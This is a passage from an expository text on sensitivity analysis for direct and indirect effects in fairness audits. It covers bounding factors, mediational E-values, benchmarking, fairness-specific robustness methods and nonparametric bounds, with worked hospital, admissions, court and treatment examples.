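The true direct effect is at least the estimated ratio divided by this factor. If both ratios are 2, the factor is 4/3, so when the estimated direct effect is 1.5, the true one could be as low as 1.125. Under the same assumptions, the true indirect effect is at most 4/3 times its estimate.

The factor of 4/3 comes from a worst case. Suppose that, among patients with the same attendance, all the minority patients but only half of the majority patients are frail, and that frailty doubles the refusal rate. The minority patients' refusal rate is then 30%. If only half of them were frail, their average rate would be 22.5%, with 30% for the frail patients and 15% for the others. The difference in frailty therefore inflates their rate by a factor of 30/22.5, or 4/3. Removing that difference reduces the direct effect from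 10 percentage points to 2.5.

The actual error is often smaller than the bound. At the university that marked women down, women from elsewhere were 4.33 times as likely to be admitted as women from the state, and applicants from elsewhere were up to twice as common among women as among men in the same department. With these ratios, the error could be at most a factor of 1.63. The mediation formula gave 40% where the true figure was 32%, an error of a factor of 1.25.

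The bound also covers a hidden cause like willingness to accept care in the ivermectin example, which affected the mediator in one group and the outcome in the other. An auditor using ρ would miss this cause because the errors are unrelated within each group, so ρ is zero.

### The mediational E-value

Instead of guessing the ratios, an auditor can ask how large they would have to be to reduce the direct effect to a ratio of 1, meaning no effect. If both ratios are equal, the answer for an estimated ratio R is

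E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

This is the mediational E-value. *Sensitivity analysis in observational research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value for total effects, and the mediational version applies the same formula to a direct or indirect effect. For R = 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. One ratio can be smaller than this if the other is larger, but neither can be below 1.5. For example, if the imbalance ratio is 1.6, the outcome ratio must be at least 9.

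For the six Berkeley departments, under the mediation formula, women would have had an admission rate of 51.6% if they had chosen departments as the men did, compared with 44.5% for men. The ratio of these rates is 1.16, and the E-value is about 1.59. A hidden cause could not account for all of women's apparent advantage if both of its ratios were below 1.59, but a stronger one might.

Ding and VanderWeele apply the method to gene variants that raise the risk of lung cancer, partly through smoking. The estimated direct effect was a ratio of 1.72 (95% confidence interval: 1.34 to 2.21). The E-value was 2.83 for the estimate and 2.02 for the lower end of the interval. An auditor should report both, because the second is sometimes much lower. In *Short Interdelivery Interval and Neonatal Acid–Base Status, Postpartum Anemia, and Postnatal Depression* (2026), the E-values for several total effects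 range from 2.32 to 3.88 for the estimates but only from 1.00 to 1.61 for the ends of the intervals nearest to no effect.

The main criticism of E-values is that people read them without asking whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. The E-value depends only on the estimate, so an estimate of 1.5 gives an E-value of 2.37 whether the audit recorded almost everything the surgeons knew or nothing but attendance. A hidden cause with ratios of 2.37 is much less plausible in the first case.

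*The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities* reports mediational E-values of 1.92 for women and 3.06 for men in a study of older German workers, and calls the study's E-values relatively high. But 1.92 corresponds to an effect ratio of only about 1.3. Judging whether 1.92 is reassuring would require naming a possible hidden cause, such as childhood poverty, and estimating how strong it is.

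Some researchers misinterpret the E-value. *Body Mass Index as a Potential Mediator* (2025) reports an E-value of 1.44 and describes it as an association between the exposure and the outcome, but it describes a hidden cause. A more common shortcut is to treat the imbalance ratio as the association between the hidden cause and the mediator. Ding and VanderWeele cite work by Sander Greenland showing that the imbalance is usually smaller than both this association and the association between A and M, so they suggest that the imbalance should be small when A is only weakly related to M.

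This rule can fail badly. In Model 2 of the two universities with identical records, men and women chose the two campuses in equal proportions, so sex and campus were unrelated. But all the men at the north campus came from the north and all the women there came from the south, which made the imbalance ratio infinite. An auditor who relied on the weak relationship between A and M would have ruled out the hidden cause that produced the whole error.

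E-values can also make a result look too fragile. Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024), in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*, give an example with an estimated direct ratio of 1.39 and an E-value of 2.13. The outcome rate in the group with A = 0 was 54%, and the nested average had to be at least 59% based on the records alone, so no hidden common cause of M and Y could have explained away the direct effect. The paper's tighter bounds require a binary mediator, and they usually gave no improvement in a million simulated cases. But the improvement was sometimes large when there was one, so the bounds are worth checking in an audit with a binary mediator.

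### Comparing hidden causes with recorded ones

An auditor can use benchmarking to judge whether a hidden cause of a given strength is plausible. The auditor removes a recorded covariate from the analysis, checks how much the result changes, and asks whether a hidden cause could change it more.

Suppose the hospital audit also adjusts for age, which ethnicity does not affect. Removing age lowers the estimated direct effect from 0.10 to 0.06, as a hidden cause with d = 0.08 would. The direct effect disappears at d = −0.2, so to eliminate it, a hidden cause would have to be two and a half times as influential as age and act in the opposite direction. People who know the hospital can discuss this comparison with age more easily than a correlation of −0.20.

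*Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity* (2025) uses this approach with a large group of British adolescents. The researchers left out each recorded confounder in turn to get a plausible range for the bias, then subtracted the bias from their original estimates. They state that this assumes a hidden confounder would have an effect comparable to a recorded one's.

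There is often no good reason to believe that a hidden cause is no stronger than the measured covariates. Hospitals record age because it is easy to record, and a surgeon's impression of a patient may matter far more. If the auditor has already adjusted for the strongest causes, the remaining ones may well be weaker, but the auditor has to defend that claim about the hospital. Several modest hidden causes can also add up to more than any single covariate, so it helps to remove related covariates together.

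The comparison can also mislead. If the file contains both age and the number of long-term illnesses, removing age may change little because the illness count contains much of the same information. A covariate that strongly affects attendance but barely affects scores will also make little difference, even though a hidden cause could strongly affect both. Because M is a collider, adjusting for it can link age with frailty. The apparent importance of age then includes part of the bias the auditor is trying to measure.

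In 2020, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett addressed this last problem for ordinary regression by expressing the comparison in shares of variance explained. Ding extends their work to linear mediation models in *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for the Baron–Kenny Approach to Mediation with Unmeasured Confounding*, and allows hidden common causes among A, M and Y.

The auditor should not benchmark against a covariate that A affects. If ethnicity affects income, removing income from the analysis changes which paths count as direct, so the estimate may move even if income causes no confounding.

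### Several mediators

With two mediators, M1 followed by M2, there are four paths from A to Y: direct, through M1 alone, through M2 alone, and through both. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) shows that each path has eight possible effects, depending on the baselines chosen for the other paths, and that there are 24 ways to choose one effect per path so that they add up to the total effect. With three mediators, there are eight paths and 40,320 ways.

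Some of these effects are not identified even without hidden causes, because M1 is a recanting witness, like pneumonia in the AZT example. Computing them requires knowing how M1(0) and M1(1) are related within the same person. Daniel and colleagues represent this relationship with a number κ, whose square is the share of the unexplained variation in M1 that stays the same whichever value A takes. If κ = 1, someone whose M1 is unusually high under one value of A would have an equally unusual M1 under the other, while if κ = 0, the two are unrelated given the recorded covariates. The data do not determine κ, so the researchers vary it from 0 to 1.

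They applied this to 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by about 7.6 mmHg, of which about 5 came through the direct path and about 3 through a liver enzyme alone. The effects through body mass index were close to zero. Lowering κ from 1 to 0 changed each estimate by at most about 0.2 mmHg.

This is reassuring about the recanting witness but does not address hidden common causes. Daniel and colleagues assume there are none and say their analysis does not test that assumption. An auditor who varied κ and found little change would still know nothing about the effect of a hidden common cause of M and Y (M ↔ Y).

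*Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* extends VanderWeele's bias formula to interventional effects with several mediators. These effects are defined by assigning people mediator values drawn at random from a group instead of the values they would have had. To keep the formulas simple, the researchers assume a single hidden cause with two values.

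### Hidden causes that the protected attribute affects

Most of these methods assume that A does not affect the hidden cause. This is often reasonable in a drug trial where the hidden cause is genetic, but much less so in a fairness audit. Race and sex can affect family wealth, schooling, health and confidence, which are the hidden causes an auditor is most likely to suspect.

Suppose that belonging to a minority reduces an applicant's family wealth, and that wealth affects both occupation and loan approval. Wealth is then a recanting witness for the effect through occupation, so even a lender that recorded everyone's wealth could not identify this effect without further assumptions. Adding wealth to the file would therefore not give a single result for a sensitivity analysis to estimate. If every equation is linear, the algebra for d still holds, but the "direct effect" includes the path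 from ethnicity to approval through wealth.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | Can A affect the hidden cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | ρ, or two shares of variance | No, the cause must come before A |
| VanderWeele's bias formula, simplest form | γ and λ | No |
| Bounding factor and mediational E-value | Two ratios, or none for the E-value | No |
| Unequal variances | Nothing, but the hidden cause must act alike in both groups | No |
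| Cross-world correlation | κ | Assumes no hidden common causes |

A hidden cause that is only associated with A, such as where a family settled, is less of a problem. Ding and VanderWeele show that in this case their lower bound still holds for the direct effect among people with A = 0, though not for the whole population.

*Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects* (VanderWeele and Chiba, 2014) presents a method for common causes of M and Y that A affects. If the data include such causes, the bias formulas for interventional effects can also account for them while treating another common cause as hidden.

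*The Mediating Role of Systemic Inflammation and Moderating Role of Race/Ethnicity* examines how much of the difference in dementia between racial groups in the United States is mediated by inflammation. A gene variant, APOE-ε4, is associated with both inflammation and dementia, and Black participants in the study were more likely to carry it. The researchers' graph treats the variant as a common cause of inflammation and dementia that racial category affects. They therefore estimated a randomized version of the indirect effect alongside the usual one, and calculated mediational E-values for both. The E-values measure how strong an additional hidden common cause would have to be to explain away each estimate, but the choice between the two versions of the effect depends on whether the arrow from race to the gene variant belongs in the graph.

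## Sensitivity analyses made for fairness audits

Fairness researchers have built their own sensitivity analyses, which differ in the hidden causes they allow and in what they measure. None of the four tools below can bound a direct or indirect effect when a hidden cause links M and Y. They instead address hidden links between a program's inputs, hidden causes associated with the protected attribute, faulty records, and decision-makers who knew more than the file contains.

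### Hidden links between a program's inputs

A university that wants a fair prediction can build one from an assumed graph, but the prediction may stop being fair if the graph omits a hidden cause. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how unfair it could become. In their main example, a law school predicts first-year grades from undergraduate grades (G) and admission test scores (L). Race (A) affects both, and undergraduate grades affect test scores:

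G = f_G(A) + e_G

L = f_L(A, G) + e_L

This is an additive noise model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus an error. If nothing hidden links the two errors, the school can satisfy counterfactual fairness by using only the errors as inputs. It then judges applicants by how far they did better or worse than the equations predict for someone of their race. But a hidden cause such as family income could affect both grades and test scores, which would make the errors correlated. The procedure for checking this has five steps:

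1. Fit the equations on the assumption that the errors are unrelated, and train a predictor that uses only those errors.
2. Fit the equations to the same data again, this time assuming a particular correlation between the errors.
3. Use the second set of equations to work out what each applicant's grades and test score would have been if the applicant's race had been different.
4. Run the original predictor on these altered records. It still uses the first set of equations to calculate the errors.
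5. Square the change in each applicant's prediction and take the average.

The result is zero if the predictions do not change. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 5 with stronger correlations and asks experts how strong the correlation can be before it becomes implausible. The paper's abstract describes the result as the largest difference between two fair predictors, but the calculation compares one predictor's outputs on real and altered records.

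With three or more inputs, the auditor has to choose a correlation for every pair of errors, and some combinations are impossible. For example, if two errors are uncorrelated, a third cannot have a correlation of 0.8 with both, because the limit is about 0.71. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that searches the possible combinations for the worst one, keeping the correlations below a chosen maximum.

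They tried the method on records of US law students and on a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. They used the survey to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organization. In both datasets, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, levelled off, then rose again as the correlation approached its maximum. The researchers suspect that a slight misfit in the equations caused the first rise in the law school data, and that numerical instability caused the last.

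Two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not, scored worse than the fair predictor at every correlation tested. However, their scores measured a different quantity, how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's on the real records, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the fair predictor is robust.

A low score can also be uninformative for a path-specific audit. Suppose belonging to a minority lowers undergraduate grades by 0.4 points, and a regression of test scores on race and grades gives coefficients of −2 for race and 5 for each grade point. The total effect of race on test scores is then −2 − 0.4 × 5 = −4. Now suppose a hidden cause has inflated the coefficient on grades from its true value of 3. The true coefficient on race is then −2.8, and the total effect is −2.8 − 0.4 × 3, which is still −4.

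Both sets of equations therefore imply the same altered test score for every applicant, so the prediction does not change. The unfairness score would be zero, although the effect through grades has shrunk from −2 to −1.2. The score is zero for any correlation if the equations are linear and the analyst fits them in the ordinary way. Kilbertus and colleagues penalize large coefficients when fitting their equations, which is one reason their scores can differ from zero. Counterfactual fairness concerns the total effect across all paths, and a hidden cause of two inputs mainly affects how that total is divided between the paths.

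They also outline a path-specific version but don't test it. Its predictor uses the recorded values of inputs on allowed paths, but only the errors of inputs on forbidden paths. This could help in auditing the lender when the path through home address is forbidden, the path through occupation is allowed, and family wealth affects both home address and occupation.

The method suits a computer program but does not cover a hidden cause that links an input to a human decision.

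### Hidden causes linked to the protected attribute

Schröder and colleagues calculate a range for each of the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity. They allow hidden causes to link A to Y, A to M and A to Z. They limit the strength of these links with the generalized marginal sensitivity model, which Dennis Frauen and colleagues published in 2023.

When A has two values, the model's sensitivity parameter, Γ, limits how much a hidden cause could change the odds that a person belongs to one group, compared with other people who have the same recorded background. At Γ = 1, the hidden cause is unrelated to A. At Γ = 2, it can at most double or halve the odds, so if half of the defendants with a certain background belong to a minority, the minority's share among those who also have some hidden characteristic in common must be between one third and two thirds. The auditor can choose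 separate values of Γ for the mediator and the outcome.

The direct and indirect parts contain nested counterfactuals such as Y(0, M(1)), and the sensitivity model cannot handle these directly because it considers only one intervention at a time. Schröder and colleagues therefore break them up:

1. Write the nested average as a sum over the values of M and Z. Each term multiplies the probability of an outcome under one value of A by the probability of a mediator value under the other.
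2. Separate what the records already show. For example, the outcomes of majority defendants are known, so only the outcomes that minority defendants would have had as members of the majority are uncertain.
3. Use Γ to find the highest and lowest possible values of each uncertain probability.
4. Combine these values to get the largest and smallest possible effect.

Among defendants with the same criminal record and background in a hypothetical court, judges imprison 40% of minority defendants and 30% of majority defendants. If there are no hidden causes, the direct part of the disparity is 10 percentage points. But judges may have heard evidence that is not in the file and differs between the groups.

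To measure the direct part, the auditor needs to know how many of the minority defendants the judges would have imprisoned if they had treated them as members of the majority. With rates this low, the answer lies between 30% divided by Γ and 30% multiplied by Γ:

| Γ | Minority defendants imprisoned if treated as majority | Direct part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10 points |
| 1.2 | 25% to 36% | 4 to 15 points |
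| 1.33 | 22.5% to 40% | 0 to 17.5 points |
| 2 | 15% to 60% | −20 to 25 points |

The range first includes zero at a Γ of about 1.33. The auditor must then judge whether the unrecorded evidence could change the odds of being from the minority by a third. Schröder and colleagues recommend searching for this threshold when nobody knows the strength of the hidden cause. When people have some idea of its strength, the auditor can set Γ by comparing the hidden cause with a recorded variable.

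### What the simulations and the prison data show

In simulations with 20,000 people per dataset, the ranges contained the true effects when Γ was large enough. Schröder and colleagues then used the ranges to train a predictor, requiring its worst-case effects to stay below a limit. A predictor's formula is known, so only the mediator's probabilities are uncertain.

The table gives results for a simulated hidden cause of A and Y. The last column is the chance that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

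| Predictor | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Trained to be fair, ignoring hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Trained to be fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

Both kinds of fairness training greatly reduced the effects. The difference between the two is less certain, because the direct effect of the second predictor had a standard deviation of 0.05 across five runs. The protection can also reduce accuracy. At the next "confounding level", the worst-case predictor's ranking accuracy fell to 0.52, close to that of random guessing, which also has no unfair effects. Both of the other predictors scored 0.80.

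The simulations are a weak test of hidden causes because the hidden variable was nearly the same for everyone, so it could not create much of a difference between groups. Its standard deviation was only about 0.14, and a higher confounding level raised its average without increasing its spread.

Schröder and colleagues predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders in the US Survey of Prison Inmates, using only sentences of up to a year. They coded race as white or non-white and used the severity of earlier sentences as the mediator. They treated citizenship and the imprisonment of relatives as hidden causes, and set Γ to 2. With the ordinary predictor, predicted sentences were much longer for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while with the worst-case predictor they were similar. The mean squared error rose from 3.24 with the ordinary predictor to 4.96 with the worst-case one.

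The training was designed to produce similar sentences, so their similarity does not show how much judges discriminated. The survey also covers only people in prison, so it leaves out defendants who received probation or a fine.

### Why a larger Γ does not cover M ↔ Y

The proof in Schröder and colleagues' appendix assumes that each hidden cause affects only one mediator or the outcome. It explicitly excludes hidden common causes of a mediator and the outcome, or of two mediators. Their prison example may violate this assumption, because a relative's imprisonment could affect both a defendant's criminal record and the sentence. If it did, the calculated range might not contain the true effect.

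Choosing a large Γ is not a reliable way to cover such a cause, because Γ measures how strongly the cause is related to sex, which is the wrong relationship. At the two invented universities with identical records, the hidden cause was unrelated to sex, so the correct value of Γ was 1. At that value the range shrinks to the mediation formula's single answer, which was completely wrong for one of them. The same is true of the example based on Kruskal's objection, where state of residence was also unrelated to sex among applicants as a whole.

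An auditor who suspects a hidden cause of M and Y should use a method designed for it, such as the error correlation, the two ratios or the mediational E-value from the previous section. If the same cause is also linked to A, as housing or family background often is, calculating a separate range for each bias is not enough, because the two biases can add up and neither calculation includes the other.

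### Wrong labels and missing people

Sometimes the graph is right but the records are faulty. Jake Fawkes, who led the work on selection in the Adult data, returned to this problem with other researchers. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examine ordinary parity measures, which compare groups without tracing causal paths. They consider three kinds of error:

- **Proxy labels.** A company wants to predict who will be a good employee but trains its program on performance reviews, which may be biased.
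- **Selection.** A lender knows who repaid only among the applicants it accepted.
- **Other policies of the institution.** A lender sets interest rates as well as approving loans, and a higher rate makes default more likely.

Every benchmark dataset they examined that involved a real decision had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

Fawkes and colleagues' method needs only the protected attribute, the recorded result and the prediction. The auditor draws a graph of the suspected error and sets a maximum for it, such as 5% wrong labels. An optimization program then finds the largest and smallest values of the parity measure that are consistent with the data. They applied the method to 14 datasets. For each, they trained logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision tree classifiers to satisfy six parity measures in turn, which gave 18 classifiers.

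Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions, was the most robust measure because it does not use the recorded result, so wrong labels cannot affect it. Predictive parity, which requires predictions to be correct equally often in each group, was the most fragile. Equalized odds, which compares the groups' error rates, was also fragile. When a classifier was trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people were enough to allow the largest gap mathematically possible.

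A few wrong labels can greatly change the result of a fairness audit. Suppose a file of 10,000 people includes 400 women recorded as high earners. A classifier identifies 300 of them, or 75%, and the same share of high-earning men. If the labels of those 300 women were wrong, only 100 women would really be high earners, and the classifier would have missed all of them. Errors in 3% of the file could therefore increase the gap between men and women from zero to 75 percentage points. Real errors are unlikely to fall exactly on the people the classifier identified, so the worst case is often far too pessimistic.

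Extra assumptions can narrow the range, sometimes too much. The COMPAS data record only new offences that came to official attention, so they miss people who reoffended without being caught. Suppose there are no false records of reoffending, and that within each racial group, a reoffender's chance of being caught is unrelated to the prediction. Then the people caught in each group are a representative sample of all who reoffended, and the measured share whom the classifier wrongly labelled low-risk is correct, however many others escaped. But if police pay more attention to people the classifier rates as high-risk, that share is wrong. Fawkes and colleagues recommend running the analysis with few assumptions before adding any, so that the auditor can see which ones produce the result.

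The study's appendix applies the method to counterfactual fairness and to total and spurious effects when people are missing from the data. The ranges widen in proportion to the share of people missing. The study does not test path-specific effects, including direct and indirect effects, so an auditor should not treat the robustness of demographic parity as evidence that a direct effect is robust.

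### When the decision-maker saw more than the record

If doctors knew more than the chart shows, equal treatment rates could hide discrimination against a sicker group, and differences in need could justify unequal rates.

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) compares racial groups by the share of patients who received a treatment among those who would have died without it. This comparison doesn't require a list of everything the doctor saw. Nobody can identify the individual patients who would have died, because a treated patient's outcome without treatment is unknown. But if the treatment is new, records from before it existed show how often similar patients died without it.

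A sensitivity analysis can be informative even if it places no limit on hidden causes. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50. At most ten of the treated patients did not need the treatment, so between 40 and 50 did. The treatment rate among the 90 patients in need is therefore between 44% and 56%, whatever the doctors knew when they chose whom to treat.

Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 patients would die and doctors treat 50. On these totals alone, the rate among those in need could be anything from 0% to 100%. Then the auditor separates the patients by age:

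| Patients | Number | Would die without treatment | Treated | Treated among those who would die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 to 40 |
| Younger | 50 | 5 | 10 | 0 to 5 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 35 to 45 |

The range is now 70% to 90%.

Byun and colleagues used this approach to study Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, in a database of 18.4 million US patients from 76 centres. Of the roughly 7.1 million with confirmed infections, they analysed those who were eligible for the drug and had not been admitted to hospital. Very few of these patients would have died without treatment, so the calculation with no limit on hidden causes gave useless ranges. For example, if one patient in 100 would die without treatment and doctors treat ten, that patient may or may not be among the ten.

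The researchers therefore added a sensitivity parameter, γ. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, it limits the ratio between the treatment rates of those who would survive without the drug and those who would not. If t is the overall treatment rate for such patients and r is their risk of dying without the drug, the treatment rate among those in need lies between

t / [r + γ(1 − r)] and t / [r + (1 − r)/γ]

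Black patients in need were treated at a lower rate than white patients in need for any γ up to 1.11, and at a lower rate than Asian patients in need for any γ up to 1.21. Above those values, the ranges of possible treatment rates overlapped, so a hidden cause could have explained the gap.

To judge whether 1.11 is large, Byun and colleagues calculated a similar ratio for diabetes, which raises the risk of severe COVID-19, and got 1.09. They conclude that only a hidden cause more influential than diabetes could explain the disparity between Black and white patients. But the two ratios are close, and several minor symptoms missing from the record could together have more influence than diabetes.

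In another way, though, the result is stronger than it looks from the 1.11 figure. Suppose that 1% of patients would die without the drug, and that doctors treat 20% of Black patients and 25% of white patients. At γ = 1.11, the treatment rate among patients who need the drug could be anywhere from 18.0% to 22.2% for Black patients and from 22.5% to 27.7% for white patients. To close the gap, doctors would have to be unusually good at identifying the Black patients in need and unusually bad at identifying the white ones. If they used the hidden information similarly in both groups, the two rates would rise or fall together and the gap would remain.

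The comparison also assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics had the same risk of death without treatment before and after Paxlovid became available. A new variant or unrecorded vaccinations could change that risk. The study gives evidence of an unequal result, but its method does not separate the paths that could have caused it. Black patients in need may have received less Paxlovid because doctors treated them differently, because they lived further from a pharmacy, or because they had no regular doctor.

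### Applying this to officials

Byun and colleagues suggest using the same design for public services, such as housing assistance. Suppose that before a city had such a programme, 80% of families in a certain situation became homeless, and the rate was the same in two ethnic groups. The city then starts a programme. Officials interview every family but do not record what they learn, and they help 60% of families in the first group and 30% in the second.

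Of every 100 families in the first group, 80 would become homeless without help. At least 40 of the 60 families helped must be among these 80, so between 50% and 75% of those in need receive help. In the second group, between 10 and 30 of the families in need receive help, or 12.5% to 37.5%. The ranges do not overlap, so the officials could not have helped families in need at equal rates, whatever they learned in the interviews. This conclusion requires no assumption about γ, but it depends on the risk of homelessness having stayed the same.

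Prosecutors and judges are harder to audit this way because courts seldom stop charging or detaining people for long enough to provide a comparison period. Records from a similar place without the policy could replace an earlier period, if the people there face the same risks. Otherwise, the auditor has to assume a limit on the strength of the hidden information. Byun and colleagues mention a framework by Ashesh Rambachan and Amanda Coston that limits differences in average outcomes instead of differences in the chance of treatment, and does not need data from before a treatment existed.

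An auditor who wants the direct effect of race on a charging decision (Y) may also lack witness statements that the prosecutor read. If the strength of this evidence is related only to race and the decision, the auditor can use the range based on Γ. But if the mediator (M) is the number of earlier convictions, and the arrestee's neighbourhood affects both those convictions and how willing witnesses are to testify, then neighbourhood is a hidden common cause of M and Y. The auditor then needs one of the methods from the previous section.

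### Which tool for which hidden cause

| What the auditor suspects | Suitable tool | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden cause links two inputs of a program, such as grades and test scores | Kilbertus and colleagues | How far a supposedly fair prediction could change with the protected attribute, over all paths together |
| A hidden cause links A to the outcome, to a mediator or to a confounder, but does not link M and Y | Schröder and colleagues | Ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious parts |
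| A hidden cause links M and Y, and A does not affect it | Error correlation, VanderWeele's bias formula, or Ding and VanderWeele's two ratios | Corrected direct and indirect effects, or a limit on how far they could be wrong |
| A hidden cause links M and Y, and A affects it | VanderWeele and Chiba's method | Direct and indirect effects under assumed strengths of the hidden cause |
| The decision-maker saw unrecorded signs of need, and records exist from before the treatment or service | Byun and colleagues | A range for each group's treatment rate among people in need, without separating paths |
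| The recorded results are wrong, or people are missing from the file | Fawkes and colleagues | Ranges for ordinary parity measures, but not for direct or indirect effects |

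## Bounds when the strength of hidden causes is unknown

A sensitivity analysis requires an assumption about how strong a hidden cause might be. When nobody can defend one, the auditor can instead calculate bounds, which are the smallest and largest values of the effect that fit the records when the hidden cause can have any strength.

### Sixty-four types of people

Suppose A, M and Y each have two values, a hidden cause may link M and Y, and nothing hidden affects A. The hidden cause could be anything from a gene to a whole upbringing, but it matters only through how a person's M and Y respond. There are four ways M can respond to A:

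| Response | M if A = 0 | M if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows A | 0 | 1 |
| Opposes A | 1 | 0 |

Y responds to A and M together. They have four combinations, and Y can be 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible responses. Everyone therefore belongs to one of 4 × 16 = 64 types. A hidden common cause makes some pairings of an M response with a Y response more common than others. The method allows every possible mix of pairings, so it does not need cross-world independence. It has five steps:

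1. Give each type an unknown frequency. The frequencies add up to 1, and they are the same in both groups because nothing hidden affects A.
2. Work out what the records would show for each type. Someone whose M follows A, and whose Y is 1 only if A and M both are, would appear as M = 0, Y = 0 in one group and M = 1, Y = 1 in the other.
3. Match the frequencies to the records. For example, P(M = 1, Y = 1 | A = 1) is the combined frequency of 16 types. There are eight sums like this, four for each group.
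4. Calculate Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) for each type. It is 1 for 16 types, −1 for another 16 and 0 for the rest.
5. Use a linear program, a standard optimization routine, to find the frequencies that make the average of these differences as small as possible while reproducing all eight sums. Then do the same for the largest average.

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl developed this technique in the 1990s. Arvid Sjölander used it in 2009 to derive formulas for bounds on the direct effect. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) reproduces these formulas. The bounds are "sharp", meaning that every value between them fits the records under some model, so only more data or more assumptions could narrow them.

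### A mediator that looks like a coin toss

If M is 1 for half of each group and Y always equals A, as in the records of the two invented universities, the direct effect can be anything from 0 to 1.

This is because a person's direct effect depends on their type. If a person's M does not depend on A, then Y(1, M(0)) equals Y(1), which is 1, so that person's direct effect is 1. If M does depend on A, no record shows Y(1, M(0)), which could be 0 or 1. M might follow A for half of the people and oppose it for the other half, as in Model 2 of those universities, where the direct effect is zero for everyone.

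### A mediator that barely responds

In an invented hospital, A is 1 for minority patients, M is 1 for a missed appointment, and Y is 1 if surgeons refuse to operate. Majority patients miss 25% of appointments and minority patients miss 35%. Surgeons refuse 20% of majority patients and 50% of minority patients, so the total effect is 0.30.

Assume that belonging to the minority never makes anyone keep an appointment they would otherwise have missed. The rise in missed appointments from 25% to 35% then means that A changes M for exactly 10% of patients. Only these patients can have an indirect effect, and for each of them it lies between −1 and 1. The average indirect effect therefore lies between −0.10 and 0.10, and the average direct effect between 0.20 and 0.40. So the surgeons treat minority patients worse by at least 20 percentage points, however strongly frailty or any other hidden cause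 affects M and Y.

The assumption about appointments does most of the work here. To see how much, suppose that surgeons refuse 10% of all majority patients after a missed appointment and 10% after an attended one, and that the figures for minority patients are 20% and 30%. Different assumptions then give these results:

| Assumption | Types left | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the graph | 64 | −0.15 to 0.70 |
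| Minority status never prevents a missed appointment | 48 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| In addition, neither a missed appointment nor minority status itself ever prevents a refusal | 18 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| No hidden causes, and cross-world independence (the mediation formula) | – | 0.29 |

The third row is a poor basis for an audit because it assumes that minority status never directly prevents a refusal. The direct effect then cannot be negative, so the auditor has assumed the direction of any discrimination before looking for it.

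The assumption in the second row is more defensible but could still be false, for example if some minority patients live with relatives who drive them to appointments. The records would contradict it only if minority patients missed fewer appointments than majority patients, overall or in some recorded subgroup. Suppose a share d of patients would miss the appointment only if they belonged to the majority. Then a share 0.10 + d would miss it only if they belonged to the minority, so M changes for 0.10 + 2d of patients. The direct effect is at least 0.20 − 2d, a bound that stays positive until d reaches 10%.

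Bounds can therefore settle an audit when A changes the mediator M for only a few people, because the direct effect can differ from the total effect by at most the share of people whose M changes. Similar group averages of M don't show that this share is small. In the coin-toss example, assuming that nobody's M moves in the opposite direction to A would give a direct effect of exactly 1, but the true value in Model 2 is 0.

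The Berkeley records are at the opposite extreme. Every department drew fewer than half of the men and fewer than half of the women, so the records fit a model in which every applicant would have chosen a different department if their sex had been different. The average of Y(1, M(0)) could then be anything from 0% to 100%. Subtracting the men's admission rate of 44.5% gives a direct effect between −44.5 and +55.5 percentage points, so we cannot determine its sign from the records without further assumptions.

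All of these ranges assume that nothing hidden affects A. Richardson and colleagues show that if a hidden cause may affect both A and Y, even the total effect has a range one unit wide that always includes zero.

### PC-Fairness

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the method of types to fairness measures on larger graphs. The extended method can bound an effect along any chosen paths, for everyone or for people with particular characteristics, and it handles recanting witnesses as well as hidden causes. The auditor chooses a tolerance, which was 0.1 in the experiments. With that tolerance, the predictor is fair if both bounds are within 0.1 of zero, and unfair if both are above 0.1 or both are below −0.1. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell from the data whether the predictor is fair.

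The first test used simulated records of four binary variables with a hidden cause. The ranges contained the true effect in all four groups, but each was one unit wide. One ran from −0.45 to 0.55 when the true effect was 0.15. A range this wide is almost certain to contain the true effect, and none of the four could support a verdict.

The results were much better on simulated data without hidden causes, where the only obstacle was a recanting witness. The true effect was 0.179, and the method gave a range of 0.177 to 0.184, while an earlier method gave −0.26 to 0.27. Daniel and colleagues also found that a recanting witness made little difference in their drinking study, but the same may not hold for other data.

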